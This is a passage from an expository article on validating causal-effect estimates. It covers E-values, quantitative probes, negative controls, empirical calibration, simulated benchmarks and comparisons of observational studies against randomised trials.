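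This algorithm's graphs can't contradict each other, partly because they rule out so little. They allow for confounding everywhere, so they never determine the size of an effect. Faller and colleagues argue that agreement is strong evidence only when the graphs are specific enough to rule out a lot. Requiring specific graphs helps, but an unrecorded confounder is missing from every subset, so an algorithm that wrongly assumes there is none can make the same mistake each time.

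People and language models often make causal claims about one pair of variables at a time, and these claims can also conflict. Suppose education, income and health each have a correlation of 0.5 with the other two. Someone claims that education raises income, education improves health, and income improves health, and that each of these effects fully explains the correlation between its two variables.

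These claims don't fit together well. Education raises health by 0.5 in total, of which 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 goes through income, so the direct effect is 0.25. Because education affects both income and health, it adds 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125 to their correlation. The effect of income on health adds another 0.5, for a total of 0.625. For the claims to match the observed correlation of 0.5, hidden confounding must contribute exactly −0.125.

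*Evaluating Bivariate Causal Statements Based on Mutual Compatibility* (Jahn and Janzing, 2026) uses this reasoning to score sets of claims. Jahn and Janzing assume that a model of all the variables should need less hidden confounding than the separate claims do, since it includes more of the common causes. A negative score, as in this example, is evidence against the claims, but a positive score is inconclusive because plausible claims can still be false. When they scored language models' claims about socioeconomic indicators, models that performed better in general tended to get better scores.

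### Learning from rare events

Sometimes a system changes without anyone running an experiment. If a database fails, engineers can see which other services slow down. *Falsifying Causal Graphs With Outlier Events* (Orchard, Faller and Janzing, 2026) uses such events to test causal graphs, on the principle that "weak outliers rarely cause strong ones".

Suppose a database fault slows down an application, which in turn slows down a web page. The application is slower than 99.99% of the time, and the page is slower than 99% of the time. An engineer's graph wrongly has the database affecting the page and the page affecting the application. A 1-in-100 event would then have caused a 1-in-10,000 event. Events are scored by

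S = −ln(probability of an event at least this extreme)

so the application scores 9.2 and the page scores 4.6. If the graph were right, a jump this large would typically have a probability of at most e^−(9.2 − 4.6) = 0.01. The test covers both services that were not at fault, so the chance of at least one such jump is about 1 − 0.99² = 0.02. A single event is enough to reject the graph at the 5% level.

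The test can detect a graph in which a variable that the fault affected has no causes, or only causes that the fault didn't affect. It can also detect reversed cause and effect, which was the engineer's mistake. It can miss errors in parts of the graph that the fault didn't reach.

The simplest version also requires at most one path between any two variables, and engineers must know where the fault started or at least how many faults there were. They also can't run the test on an event they chose because it looked extreme, since that would make false rejections more likely.

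Orchard and colleagues applied their tests to a cloud application. Engineers often assume that the causal graph of such an application is its map of which service calls which, with the arrows reversed. In heavy traffic, the tests rejected this graph for almost every fault, although it had done better than chance in the permutation test. Both results can be right, since a graph can be much better than a random one and still have wrong arrows. On measurements of light from a laboratory device with a well-understood graph, the new tests raised no more false alarms than expected.

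### How strong would a hidden confounder have to be?

None of these checks can rule out hidden confounding in the hospital's records, but a sensitivity analysis can estimate how much confounding it would take to overturn a result. One common measure is the E-value, which Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding introduced in 2017.

Suppose a hidden characteristic is *a* times as common among treated people as among untreated people, and multiplies the chance of the outcome by at most *b*. If the treatment has no effect, this characteristic can make the outcome look more common among treated people by a factor of at most

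ab / (a + b − 1)

The E-value is the value that *a* and *b* would need if they were equal and just large enough to explain the observed risk ratio, RR. Setting a = b = E and solving for E gives

E = RR + √(RR · (RR − 1))

In the game study, players who fought were 1.19 times as likely to return after adjustment for the digital wallet. Dang and colleagues report an E-value of 1.66, which they don't find reassuring. Three of the four characteristics they recorded had risk ratios of 2.9 to 8.7 with fighting and about 1.5 with returning. By the formula above, a hidden characteristic with ratios of 2.9 and 1.5 could produce a risk ratio of up to 1.28, more than enough to explain the 1.19.

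One of an unmeasured confounder's two associations can be weaker than the E-value if the other is strong enough. Here, 1.5 is below the E-value of 1.66, but the stronger association with fighting makes up for it.

For the drug, the observed recovery rates are 80% and 40%, so the risk ratio is 2 and the E-value is 3.41. In model C, mild disease is nine times as common among patients who took the drug, and it makes recovery up to 3.3 times as likely. Severity alone could therefore produce a risk ratio of up to 2.6, which is more than the observed 2.

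The E-value would be 3.41 whichever of models A, B and C is true, because all three imply the same records. But the estimate of +0.40 is exactly right under model A and has the wrong sign under model C. Grünbaum and colleagues make the same criticism of sensitivity analysis in general, that it doesn't show how close an analyst's model is to the correct one. To judge whether a confounder strong enough to explain the result is likely, the hospital would need outside evidence, such as records from another hospital that show how much severity affects who gets the drug.

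## Can effects that are already known serve as a test set?

The hospital may already know some of the drug's effects, even if it doesn't know whether the drug helps patients recover. A trial might have measured how often the drug causes drowsiness, for example. Grünbaum and colleagues propose testing a causal model on such effects. They call each one a quantitative probe, and the method quantitative probing:

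1. List some effects, other than the target effect, whose values experts know at least roughly.
2. Build a model that can predict both the target effect and the probes.
3. Use the model to predict the probes.
4. Compare each prediction with the value the experts gave.
5. Decide whether to trust the model.
6. If so, use its estimate of the target effect.

The probes take the place of held-out cases. As in a held-out test, it doesn't matter how the model works inside, as long as it can output the effects.

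Many analysts compare the target estimate with what experts expect. Grünbaum and colleagues point out that this is circular, because experts who knew the target effect well enough to test a model wouldn't need the model. Probes instead require knowledge of other effects, and that knowledge can be rough. An expert might know only that an effect is positive, or that it lies between 0.25 and 0.35.

### The sprinkler example

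Grünbaum and colleagues illustrate the method with 10,000 simulated days in a garden. The data include the season, whether the sprinkler was on, whether it rained, whether the lawn was wet, and whether it was slippery. The target is how turning on the sprinkler affects whether the lawn is slippery. The two probes are that the sprinkler makes the lawn wetter and that a wet lawn is more slippery.

One model used the correct graph. For the other, the graph-finding algorithm was deliberately given the false information that a wet lawn affects the sprinkler and the rain, instead of the reverse.

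| Effect | Expected | Correct graph | Flawed graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sprinkler on wetness (probe) | Above 0 | 0.62 | 0 |
| Wetness on slipperiness (probe) | Above 0 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Sprinkler on slipperiness (target) | Unknown | 0.52 | 0 |

The flawed graph has no path of arrows from the sprinkler to slipperiness, so its estimate of the target effect is 0. It fails one probe, which is a good reason to distrust that estimate. It passes the other because the arrow from wetness to slipperiness is still correct.

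A failed probe doesn't show what went wrong. The error could be in the graph, the data cleaning or the estimation method. The expert could also have been thinking of a different quantity, such as a direct effect instead of a total one.

This example is easy because the probes nearly determine the target effect. If the sprinkler makes the lawn slippery only by making it wet, the target effect is the product of the two probes, 0.62 × 0.81 = 0.50, which is close to the estimate of 0.52. Anyone who knows that both probes are positive can rule out a target effect of 0 without building a model. When the target effect is truly unknown, probes less closely related to it are easier to find, but passing them is weaker evidence about the target.

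### Do models that pass more probes give better answers?

Grünbaum and colleagues tested this in 2,200 simulation runs. Each run used a random causal graph with seven yes-or-no variables and a dataset of 1,000 cases. An algorithm used the data and about 30% of the true arrows to infer the graph, and linear regression then estimated the effects. The target was a random pair of variables with a causal path between them, and 24 other random pairs served as probes. A model passed a probe if its estimate was within 0.1 of the true effect.

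They aborted 814 runs because of modelling problems that would have needed manual work. If those were the harder cases, the other 1,386 runs make the method look better than it is.

In these runs, models that passed a larger share of the probes had, on average, smaller errors in the target effect and fewer wrong arrows. But almost all the models passed at least 80% of the probes. One likely reason is that many probes were pairs with no causal path between them, so their true effect was zero. A model that predicts no effects would pass all of these, so if they made up 20 of the 24 probes, it would pass at least 83% overall. As with the gene experiments, a score is hard to interpret without the score of a trivial baseline.

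In 15 runs, the model passed every probe but was wrong about the target by at least 0.2. Grünbaum and colleagues give three reasons for such failures.

**Disconnected parts.** In one run, the target effect was 0.5, but the model estimated 0 because the algorithm had reversed an arrow in a part of the graph with no links to the part that the probes tested. Among the 656 runs in which the whole graph was connected, there were only four such failures. Analysts should therefore choose probes that are causally related to the target, which requires already knowing something about the graph.

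**Too few probes.** In another run, the target effect was 0.28 and the estimate was again 0. One pair of variables outside the 24 probes would have revealed the mistake, because the inferred graph implied an effect of zero for that pair and the true effect was not zero.

**Loose tolerances.** In a third run, the target effect was −0.24 and the estimate was 0. One probe had a true effect of 0.07. The model predicted 0 for it and passed, because the error was within the tolerance of 0.1.

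Grünbaum and colleagues recommend setting a separate tolerance for each probe, but a narrow tolerance also makes correct models fail. Suppose an analyst estimates each probe by comparing two groups of 500 cases, with outcomes near 50%. The standard error is about 0.03. If the errors were independent, a correct model would fail at least one of 24 probes about 4% of the time with a tolerance of 0.1, and about 95% of the time with a tolerance of 0.05.

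In all the inspected failures, the true or the estimated target effect was exactly zero because the graph had no causal path for it. None of the runs had a hidden confounder, since the algorithm had data on all seven variables. The simulation therefore doesn't show how well probing detects the hidden confounding that gives the hospital its wrong estimate of +0.40.

### Using probes to repair a model

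An analyst whose model fails a probe will probably change the model until it passes. The probe is then no longer a fair test, for the same reason that a reused test set isn't. Grünbaum and colleagues suggest splitting the probes into two sets, using one to improve the model and not looking at the other until the model is final.

They did not simulate this, because it is unclear how to automate the repairs. Experts may also know only a few effects, which makes it easier for a bad model to pass by luck. If a bad model has an independent 50% chance of passing each probe, it passes all ten of ten probes 0.1% of the time, but all five of five probes 3% of the time.

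Knowledge used to build the model can't test it either. In the sprinkler example, Grünbaum and colleagues required the correct graph to have an arrow from the sprinkler to wetness, then used the sprinkler's effect on wetness as a probe. The data still determined the sign and size of that effect, but the model could hardly have predicted zero.

### Effects that should be zero

Epidemiologists have long used negative controls to test for bias. A negative control is a treatment and an outcome with no causal link between them. *Assessing the effectiveness of empirical calibration under different bias scenarios* (Hwang, Quiroz and Gallego, 2022) mentions a study of flu vaccination that also looked at hospital stays for injuries, which the vaccine can't prevent. If vaccinated people had fewer of these stays, they were probably healthier or more careful to begin with, and this could also explain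 some of the vaccine's apparent benefit.

Negative controls can help the hospital with a problem that the simulation left out, an unrecorded confounder. Suppose model C is true but nobody recorded severity, and an analyst assumes, as in model A, that there is no confounding. The hospital knows three other effects of the drug. A trial has measured its effect on drowsiness, and its effects on blood type and on how the patient arrived at the hospital are zero, because the drug can't change either. Suppose also that 10% of mild cases and 50% of severe ones arrive by ambulance, and that severity is unrelated to drowsiness and blood type.

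| Probe | Known effect | Analyst's estimate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug on drowsiness | +0.30 | +0.30 | Pass |
| Drug on having blood type O | 0 | 0 | Pass |
| Drug on arriving by ambulance | 0 | −0.32 | Fail |

The last estimate is wrong because 14% of the patients who took the drug came by ambulance, compared with 46% of the others. This is strong evidence of the confounding that the placebo and subset tests missed. The other two probes would pass no matter how strongly severity affected recovery, so adding more like them would raise the analyst's score without making the estimate of +0.40 more credible.

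The failed probe doesn't show the drug's true effect. Doctors choose patients the same way in models B and C, so both models are consistent with the −0.32, even though the drug has no effect in one and causes harm in the other.

A negative control can also fail when the target estimate is right. Suppose patients who live far away come by ambulance more often and get the drug less often, but distance doesn't affect recovery. The drug would then seem to affect ambulance use, even though nothing confounds its effect on recovery.

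For these reasons, one common definition also requires a negative control to share its sources of bias with the target (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026, *Negative controls and how to use them*). Researchers cannot fully test this requirement and rarely defend it. Bots and colleagues cite a review of 184 papers that used negative controls, in which only 4.3% explained why they assumed shared bias.

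They add that a biased analysis can pass a negative control because there are too few data or because two biases cancel. Negative controls can also miss biases that shrink effects towards zero. If clerks sometimes record the wrong treatment at random, a real effect will look smaller than it is, but an effect of zero will still look like zero. A positive control, an effect known not to be zero, is better at detecting this problem.

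### Measuring bias with dozens of controls

Results from only a few controls can be hard to interpret. *Empirical confidence interval calibration for population-level effect estimation studies* (Schuemie, Hripcsak and colleagues, 2018) describes a study of whether childhood diseases lead to multiple sclerosis. The study included three negative controls (a broken arm, concussion and tonsil removal), and two of them had a statistically significant association with multiple sclerosis. This might mean that the whole study was unreliable, that only effects larger than those of the controls were real, or that the two results were due to chance.

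With dozens of controls, researchers can estimate how large the bias usually is and allow for it, a method called empirical calibration. In *Interpreting observational studies*, Schuemie, Ryan and colleagues (2014) tried it on real health records by applying three common study designs to drugs that, as far as anyone knows, do not cause the health problem in question. A cohort study follows people who take a drug and compares them with people who don't. A case-control study compares people who had a health problem with similar people who didn't. A self-controlled study compares each person's time on the drug with their time off it.

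| Design and outcome | Negative controls | Significant before calibration | Significant after calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohort, liver injury | 34 | 17 | 2 |
| Case-control, stomach or gut bleeding | 46 | 33 | 5 |
| Self-controlled, stomach or gut bleeding | 46 | 33 | 3 |

If the studies had no bias, about 5% of the controls would be significant by chance, or roughly two in each row.

Calibration works on the logarithm of each estimated risk ratio, so that no effect corresponds to 0:

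estimate = true effect + bias + random error

For a negative control, the true effect is 0, so the estimate consists only of bias and random error. Schuemie and colleagues assume that the biases follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and estimate both from the controls. They then judge a new estimate y, with standard error s, by

z = (y − μ) / √(σ² + s²)

The usual test is y / s. More patients make s smaller but do not change σ, so a very large study can't make a biased estimate look certain.

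The case-control study found an odds ratio of 2.2 for bleeding among people taking the antidepressant sertraline. The logarithm of 2.2 is 0.79 and the standard error is about 0.07, so the estimate is 11 standard errors from zero. But for the negative controls, μ was 0.90 and σ was 0.35, so a typical drug with no effect on bleeding had an odds ratio of about 2.5. After calibration, z is −0.3 and the result is no longer significant. In the cohort study, the tuberculosis drug isoniazid had an odds ratio of 4.0 for liver injury, which remained significant after calibration.

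Each negative control was tested using values of μ and σ estimated only from the other controls. This resembles a held-out test in which each case is an effect instead of a patient. Without this step, the controls would show good results partly because the calibration had been fitted to them.

Even a small bias can produce many false positives when the dataset is large. *Psychological stress documentation and subsequent risk of chronic inflammatory skin diseases* (2026) included 22 negative controls. The typical bias was only about 6%, yet ten of the controls were statistically significant before calibration, even at a strict threshold of 0.00625, and none were afterwards.

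### Creating positive controls

The bias may depend on the size of the true effect, so calibrating a confidence interval also requires positive controls. Schuemie and colleagues explain that real positive controls are scarce because many drug comparisons have few known effects, and the sizes of those effects are uncertain or vary between populations. Doctors who know that a drug causes a problem may also try to prevent it, which changes the effect in the records.

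So they created artificial effects of known size. As far as anyone knows, neither of the blood thinners dabigatran and warfarin causes ingrowing toenails. Adding one simulated case for each real case recorded among people taking dabigatran doubles the risk in that group. They used a statistical model to assign the simulated cases, so that these depended on patients' recorded characteristics in the same way as the real ones.

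Schuemie and colleagues tested this method on their own versions of four published studies of bleeding, using about 50 negative controls for each. The table shows how many of the 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect, before and after calibration.

| Study | No effect | Risk four times as high |
|---|---|---|
| Dabigatran, no adjustment for confounding | 47% → 98% | 22% → 98% |
| Dabigatran, matched patients | 88% → 94% | 84% → 96% |
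| Antidepressants, case-control | 30% → 96% | 6% → 91% |
| Antidepressants, self-controlled | 60% → 92% | 38% → 94% |

Coverage was also close to 95% when they left out each negative control in turn, along with the positive controls made from it. Calibration improved coverage but made the estimates less precise. In the unadjusted dabigatran study, the calibrated interval for bleeding was much wider than the original. With wider intervals, researchers raise fewer false alarms but also miss more real effects.

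The artificial cases depend only on recorded characteristics, so they don't reproduce hidden confounding. Schuemie and colleagues acknowledge that calibration may therefore underestimate the bias.

### What if the target has a different bias?

Calibration requires the target's bias to be exchangeable with the controls' biases, as *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* states formally. The biases can differ, but before seeing the results, we must have no reason to expect the target's to be larger, smaller or of a different kind. This requirement plays the same role as identical distribution in a held-out test.

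Hwang and colleagues simulated what happens when it fails. They generated 500 data sets of 50,000 people each, with a hidden confounder that affected both the treatment and the target outcome, and calibrated each estimate with five negative controls.

| Does the confounder affect the controls? | 95% intervals containing the true effect | Average interval width |
|---|---|---|
| No calibration | 31% | 0.10 |
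| Yes, as strongly as the target | 79% | 0.44 |
| Yes, with varying strength | 91% | 0.50 |
| No | 36% | 0.13 |

When the confounder didn't affect the controls, the estimates for those controls showed almost no bias, so calibration barely widened the intervals. Using 30 such controls instead of five raised coverage by only about one percentage point.

Something similar may have happened in a large study of real patients. *Improving reproducibility by using high-throughput observational studies with empirical calibration* (Schuemie, Ryan and colleagues, 2018) compared 17 treatments for depression and calculated 17,718 hazard ratios, which compare how quickly outcomes occur under two treatments. The study used 52 negative controls and up to 156 artificial positive controls for each comparison.

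Randomised trials had found that the antidepressant bupropion causes fewer sexual problems than sertraline. But in one of the study's databases, people who started bupropion were 1.43 times as likely as those who started sertraline to have a record of decreased libido, with a calibrated 95% interval of 1.09 to 1.89. Two other databases also showed a higher risk.

Schuemie and colleagues suggest that this could be due to unrecorded differences between the patients, such as sexual behaviour. Guidelines recommend bupropion to people who have had sexual side effects from other antidepressants, so doctors may have given it to people already at higher risk. The negative controls included ingrown nails, astigmatism and gallstones, which probably have little to do with this reason for choosing bupropion.

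The method also assumes a normal distribution, and *Limitations of empirical calibration of p-values using observational data* (2016) examines how it performs when that assumption fails. According to Bots and colleagues, calibrated p-values are no more reliable than ordinary ones if the controls don't represent the biases that affect the target. In *The Fine Art of Tolerance*, Zhang (2025) studies calibration with controls that are only partially valid.

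### Known effects are not a random sample

If the errors on the probes and the target were exchangeable, passing every probe would come with a guarantee. Suppose there are n probes, and the model passes all of them but is wrong about the target. Then exactly one of its n + 1 errors is too large. By symmetry, that error is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, so

P(all n probes pass and the target is wrong) ≤ 1 / (n + 1)

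With 24 probes, at most 4% of models would pass every probe and still be wrong about the target. More patients would not lower this limit, because the sample size is the number of probes. The 4% is a share of all models, including those that fail a probe, so if only 8% of models passed every probe, up to half of those could still be wrong about the target.

But experts tend to know an effect because it is large, because a trial has measured it, or because it is obviously zero, so the known effects are not a random sample. The target effect is often unknown because it is harder to estimate. The choice of genes in the yeast experiment caused a similar problem. Even in the simulation by Grünbaum and colleagues, the target always had a causal path, while many probes had none.

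The "known" values can also be wrong. If experts learned a drug's effect from ordinary hospital records, their value may be biased by the same confounding as the model's estimate. A model that ignored the confounding would then pass the test, and a correct model would fail it.

Grünbaum and colleagues leave open how to measure a probe's usefulness and how many probes a model should have to pass. The drug example suggests starting with the errors that would matter most for the target, then looking for known effects that the same errors would distort. For the hospital, one outcome that depends on severity, such as arriving by ambulance, would then be more useful than 20 that don't.

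## Does a method's record on simulations and past trials validate its next prediction?

Probes test one finished model. A hospital can also check how often the method behind the model has been right in cases where researchers knew the effect, either because they had simulated the data or because a randomised trial had measured it.

The same method can be right on one set of records and wrong on another. Adjusting for everything recorded before treatment gives the correct effect if the records include every confounder, but not if one is missing, as severity was in the hospital's original records. Past successes don't show whether the hospital's records include every confounder.

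### Data with a known answer

Synthetic data comes entirely from a program. A researcher writes equations for severity, treatment and recovery, draws random numbers, and can then look up both potential outcomes of every simulated patient. In semi-simulated data, the patients' characteristics are real but their outcomes are simulated. For example, a researcher could take the ages and severities of 10,000 real patients and use a formula to generate each one's recovery with and without the drug. A researcher can also fit a flexible model to a real data set and use it to generate new patients who resemble the real ones.

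In all these cases, researchers know the true effects, so they can calculate the effect error. But they know the true effects only because someone chose the formulas, and some methods suit those formulas better than others.

Curth, Svensson and colleagues (2021), in *Really Doing Great at Estimating CATE?*, showed how much this matters for IHDP, the data on 747 children that appeared in several earlier tests. The original study was a randomised experiment. To imitate observational records, the benchmark leaves out the treated children with nonwhite mothers, so 139 treated and 608 untreated children remain. The outcomes come from two formulas:

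outcome without treatment = exp((x + A)β)

outcome with treatment = xβ − ω

Here xβ is a weighted sum of a child's characteristics, and A is a fixed offset. Each version of the benchmark has new random weights β, most of them zero, and an ω chosen so that the average effect among treated children is 4.

Earlier work had reported an average effect error of 0.88 for TARNet, a neural network, and 3.8 for causal forest, a method based on decision trees. Curth and colleagues traced much of this gap to the formulas. The effect is the difference between a straight line and an exponential curve, so it is no simpler than the outcomes. Methods that estimate the effect directly, such as causal forest, therefore lose their usual advantage. Tree-based methods also do badly where the exponential curve is steepest.

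They then changed one formula by adding the untreated outcome to the treated one, which made the effect linear (xβ − ω). The children and their treatments stayed the same, but causal forest now did best throughout, and neural networks no longer had a clear advantage.

Averaging the errors had also exaggerated the original gap. The standard deviation of the effects ranged from 0.04 to 51.51 across 100 versions of the benchmark, so a few extreme versions dominated the average. Suppose a forest has an error of 0.4 on nine versions and 30 on the tenth, while a network has an error of 0.5 on nine and 10 on the tenth. The forest has the lower error on nine of the ten versions, but its average error is 3.36 and the network's is 1.45.

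### Do more varied simulations help?

In *Position*, Poinsot, Panayiotou and colleagues (2025) argue that the field needs better synthetic experiments, not fewer. Only synthetic data give researchers all the true answers and let them change one condition at a time. They ask researchers to state which causal models, questions and data their experiments include, how they generate them, and how often each type occurs.

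The guarantee for a held-out test also applies to simulations, so how often each type of model occurs matters. If a program draws 500 causal models at random, Hoeffding's inequality gives an interval of ±6 percentage points for how often a method is wrong about models from that program. But suppose the program draws models without confounding, like model A, 90% of the time, and confounded ones, like model C, 10% of the time. A method that ignores confounding will be right 90% of the time, but only 10% if the shares are reversed.

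*CausalProfiler* (Panayiotou, Poinsot and colleagues, 2025) provides a program that draws causal models at random from a range the user specifies, and uses it to test four neural-network methods. The table shows the mean squared error in the ATE for two types of causal model, with 500 random models of each type.

| Method | Linear equations | Equations given by small neural networks |
|---|---|---|
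| DCM | 0.153 | 0.028 |
| VACA | 0.421 | 0.009 |
| NCM | 0.462 | 0.011 |
| CausalNF | 0.463 | 0.016 |

DCM did best on linear equations and worst on the others. VACA did best on the neural-network equations, but it failed to return a usable answer in 53% of the linear cases.

A hospital would therefore need to know which type of model resembles its own situation. Panayiotou and colleagues warn that observational data alone are far from enough to determine this. The same program could generate models A, B and C, which all imply the same records. If the variables are discrete and the equations flexible enough, the program can generate any data set in the specified range, but it is very unlikely to produce some types of model unless the user asks for them.

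Poinsot and colleagues showed how a benchmark can hide this problem. They trained CausalNF on data from two causal models that imply the same observational distribution but different individual counterfactuals. CausalNF consistently learned the same model, so it made large errors whenever the other was true. It would have looked excellent on a benchmark that included only the model it learns.

Generators fitted to real data can also be unreliable. Poinsot and colleagues examined RealCause, a popular one, on IHDP data with a true average effect of about 4. The originally reported error in the generated data's average effect was 0.17. When they changed only the random seed, the error averaged 0.38 and reached 1.77. When they kept one seed and changed the version of IHDP, it averaged 0.95 and reached 9.45. The method that came first under one seed could be among the worst under another.

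Some newer methods learn from large collections of simulated systems, so a test may include systems much like those they trained on. For *CausalArena*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) built 1,200 systems to test methods that infer causal graphs, and withheld half for later tests. Some systems are purely synthetic, while others follow real-world processes or scientific equations. The ranking of the methods changed substantially between these groups and changed again on real data.

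### Do rankings carry over to real data?

Researchers who propose new methods mostly report effect errors on simulated outcomes. Companies that use these methods, for example to decide who should see an advertisement, need measures they can compute from observed outcomes. Panagopoulos (2026), in *Real vs. Semi-Simulated*, tested whether the two kinds of measure lead to the same choice of method.

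The study compared 19 methods on 112 semi-simulated data sets and five real ones, with between 747 and almost 14 million cases each. Fifteen methods combine a general strategy, such as fitting separate outcome models for treated and untreated people, with an ordinary prediction method. The other four are specialised methods, including causal forest and a neural network called DragonNet.

Three of the observable measures assess how well a method ranks people by how much they benefit. The simplest is the difference in average outcomes between treated and untreated people among the 20% with the largest predicted effects. The other two, Qini and RATE, combine this comparison over many cut-offs. Panagopoulos also used the factual error and the gap between the predicted average effect and the difference in average outcomes between treated and untreated people in the test data.

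On the semi-simulated data, DragonNet had the best average rank by effect error. But its average rank was 13 for benefit in the top 20%, 12.3 for Qini and 10.3 for RATE. It did better on factual error, with an average rank of 4.7.

Panagopoulos also compared the full rankings, using a measure of agreement that is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The ranking measures had an average agreement of 0.355 with each other and 0.256 with the measures that require both potential outcomes. The difference is statistically significant, but 100 of the 111 data sets are versions of IHDP, so the result mostly describes one benchmark. Even 0.355 is low for measures that are all supposed to show who benefits most.

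Rankings also changed between semi-simulated and real data when Panagopoulos used only observable measures. DragonNet and the X-learner, which fills in each person's missing outcome with a prediction, were the best strategies on average on semi-simulated data. On real data, strategies based on the doubly robust pseudo-outcome and the R-loss did best.

| Test | Best | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
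| Semi-simulated data, measures that need both potential outcomes | X-learner, boosted trees | Separate outcome models, boosted trees | DragonNet |
| Real data, observable measures | Single outcome model, boosted trees | R-learner and doubly robust learner, linear (tied) | R-learner, boosted trees |

The two lists have no method in common. Across all the tests together, the best three were simple strategies with boosted trees.

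Panagopoulos tested six methods on Criteo, an advertising data set with almost 14 million cases, and on a semi-simulated version with the same characteristics and treatments but invented outcomes. Separate outcome models with boosted trees did best on the invented outcomes, and the X-learner with boosted trees did best on the real ones. But the test on invented outcomes used measures that need both potential outcomes, while the test on real outcomes used measures that can be calculated from observed data, so the comparison doesn't show whether the outcomes or the measures changed the ranking.

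Observable measures compare treated and untreated people directly, so confounding biases them unless treatment was randomly assigned. Ranking measures also ignore the size of the predicted effects. If the true effects are 0.10 for one group and 0 for another, a model that predicts 0.50 and 0.40 ranks the groups perfectly but overstates both effects by 0.40.

Benefits measured on real data can also be imprecise. The smallest real data set has 1,566 people, so the top 20% contains about 313. If half of them were treated and a yes-or-no outcome occurred in about half, the measured benefit would have a 95% interval of ±11 percentage points. Some of the changes in ranking could therefore be noise. Panagopoulos's results are a good reason not to choose a method only by its error in estimating effects on simulated data, but they don't show that the methods that did best on real data estimate effects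 more accurately.

### Experiments on real systems

In some real systems, researchers can observe both outcomes. Gentzel, Garant and Jensen (2019) ran the same database queries under different settings and measured how long each took (*The Case for Evaluating Causal Models Using Interventional Measures and Empirical Data*). They then kept one result per query, with the choice of setting depending on the query's features, much as a doctor's choice of treatment depends on severity. They gave the methods only these results, and could check the predictions against the results they had withheld.

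They also fitted causal models to such data and used them to generate synthetic data that imitated the real system. The ranking of three methods sometimes differed between the real and synthetic data.

In another test, Gentzel and colleagues compared the number of wrong arrows in a graph with the error in the predicted effects. The two were only weakly related, because a wrong arrow may change the predicted effects a lot or hardly at all. They therefore want researchers to measure errors in effects directly, on real systems, in addition to running simulations.

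Few researchers tested causal models against interventions on real systems. Of 111 computer science papers on causal modelling from 2014 to 2018, 91 reported an evaluation. Of those 91, 81% used synthetic data, 14% compared predictions with the results of interventions, and only 7% made that comparison on real systems.

Tests on software use real outcomes, but the confounding is still artificial. In the database experiment, the choice of setting depended on a feature included in the data given to the methods, so their success is little evidence that they would work on hospital records that omit severity of illness.

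### Comparing observational estimates with trials

Researchers in medicine and economics usually test a method by using it to estimate, from observational data, an effect that a randomised trial has already measured. Gentzel and colleagues cite several examples, including a 2019 study by Gordon and colleagues that checked ways of measuring advertising effects against large field experiments at Facebook.

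The economist Robert LaLonde published the best-known comparison in 1986, which Imbens and Xu (2024) describe in *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods*. He used data from a randomised experiment on a programme that gave up to 12 months of job training to people with very poor employment prospects. According to the experiment, training raised men's 1978 earnings by $886. LaLonde replaced the randomised control group with people from national surveys and tried to get the same answer with the standard methods of the time.

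Men in the experiment had earned about $3,000 in 1975, compared with $14,000 and $19,000 for men in the two main survey groups. LaLonde's estimates varied widely, and many were large and negative. Tests of how well the models fitted the data did little to identify which ones matched the experiment.

In 1999, Dehejia and Wahba reached a much more optimistic conclusion using data from the same programme. They kept only the 62% of LaLonde's treated men whose 1974 earnings were known, and compared them with similar men from the surveys. Their estimates were close to the experimental result of $1,794 for this smaller group.

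Imbens and Xu applied a range of modern methods to both samples. They also tried removing people who had no good match in the other group, which changed the experimental result because it removed some trained men too.

| Men and comparison survey | Experimental effect | Observational estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Dehejia and Wahba's, first survey | $1,794 | All positive, several close |
| The same, after removing poor matches | $1,911 | Centred on the experimental effect |
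| Dehejia and Wahba's, second survey | $1,794 | $4 to $2,420 |
| The same, after removing poor matches | $306 | All negative |
| LaLonde's original men, either survey | $886 | Mostly negative |

After Imbens and Xu removed poor matches, the methods agreed with each other much more closely, but they didn't always agree with the experiment. Methods can agree because they estimate the same adjusted difference, even if that difference is not the effect of job training.

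Imbens and Xu then used 1975 earnings, which the later training could not have affected, as a negative control. The experimental estimate was close to zero, but every observational estimate was large and negative, even with the survey that had given the best results in the table. Without the experiment, nobody would have had a good reason to trust that survey's results. The check doesn't prove them wrong, though, because the main analysis adjusted for 1975 earnings and the check could not.

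With the first survey, one method's estimate of the average effect was close to the experimental result. But its estimates for men with particular characteristics ranged from −$5,667 to $7,102, while the estimates from the experimental data ranged from −$236 to $3,817.

### Emulating drug trials

Researchers now make such comparisons for drugs by imitating a trial's design in existing records, which is called target trial emulation:

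1. Copy the trial's rules about who could join, which treatments it compared, when follow-up began and which outcome it measured.
2. Find patients in the records who met these rules and started one of the treatments.
3. Match or weight the treatment groups so that their recorded characteristics are similar.
4. Estimate the effect and compare it with the trial's result.

Following the design closely can prevent serious mistakes, such as counting patients as treated from a date before they started treatment. This makes the treatment look better because the patients had to survive until they started. A Swedish study that emulated a trial called IDEAL found mortality results consistent with the trial's, but traditional analyses with errors of this kind gave the opposite result.

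In *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses*, Wang and Schneeweiss describe RCT-DUPLICATE, a project that used US insurance claims to emulate 30 completed drug trials and two that were still running. The correlation between the emulations' results and the trials' results was 0.82. It was 0.93 for the 16 trials whose design the researchers could imitate closely. For the other 16 it was 0.53, according to Becaris Publishing's *Can real-world evidence studies replicate the results of randomized clinical trials?*. The researchers made this split after seeing the results, so it needed testing on other trials.

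Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) provide a partial test in *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials*. They reviewed 106 pairs of emulations and trials from 49 studies and applied similar criteria for a close emulation. The last column of the table is derived from their counts.

| Measure of agreement | All 106 pairs | 62 close emulations | Other 44 |
|---|---|---|---|
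| Difference small enough to be due to chance | 79% | 87% | 68% |
| Emulation's estimate within the trial's 95% interval | 69% | 79% | 55% |
| Same direction and statistical significance | 50% | 58% | 39% |
| Correlation | 0.58 | 0.83 | Not reported |

Close emulations again did better, although 29 of the 106 pairs came from RCT-DUPLICATE itself.

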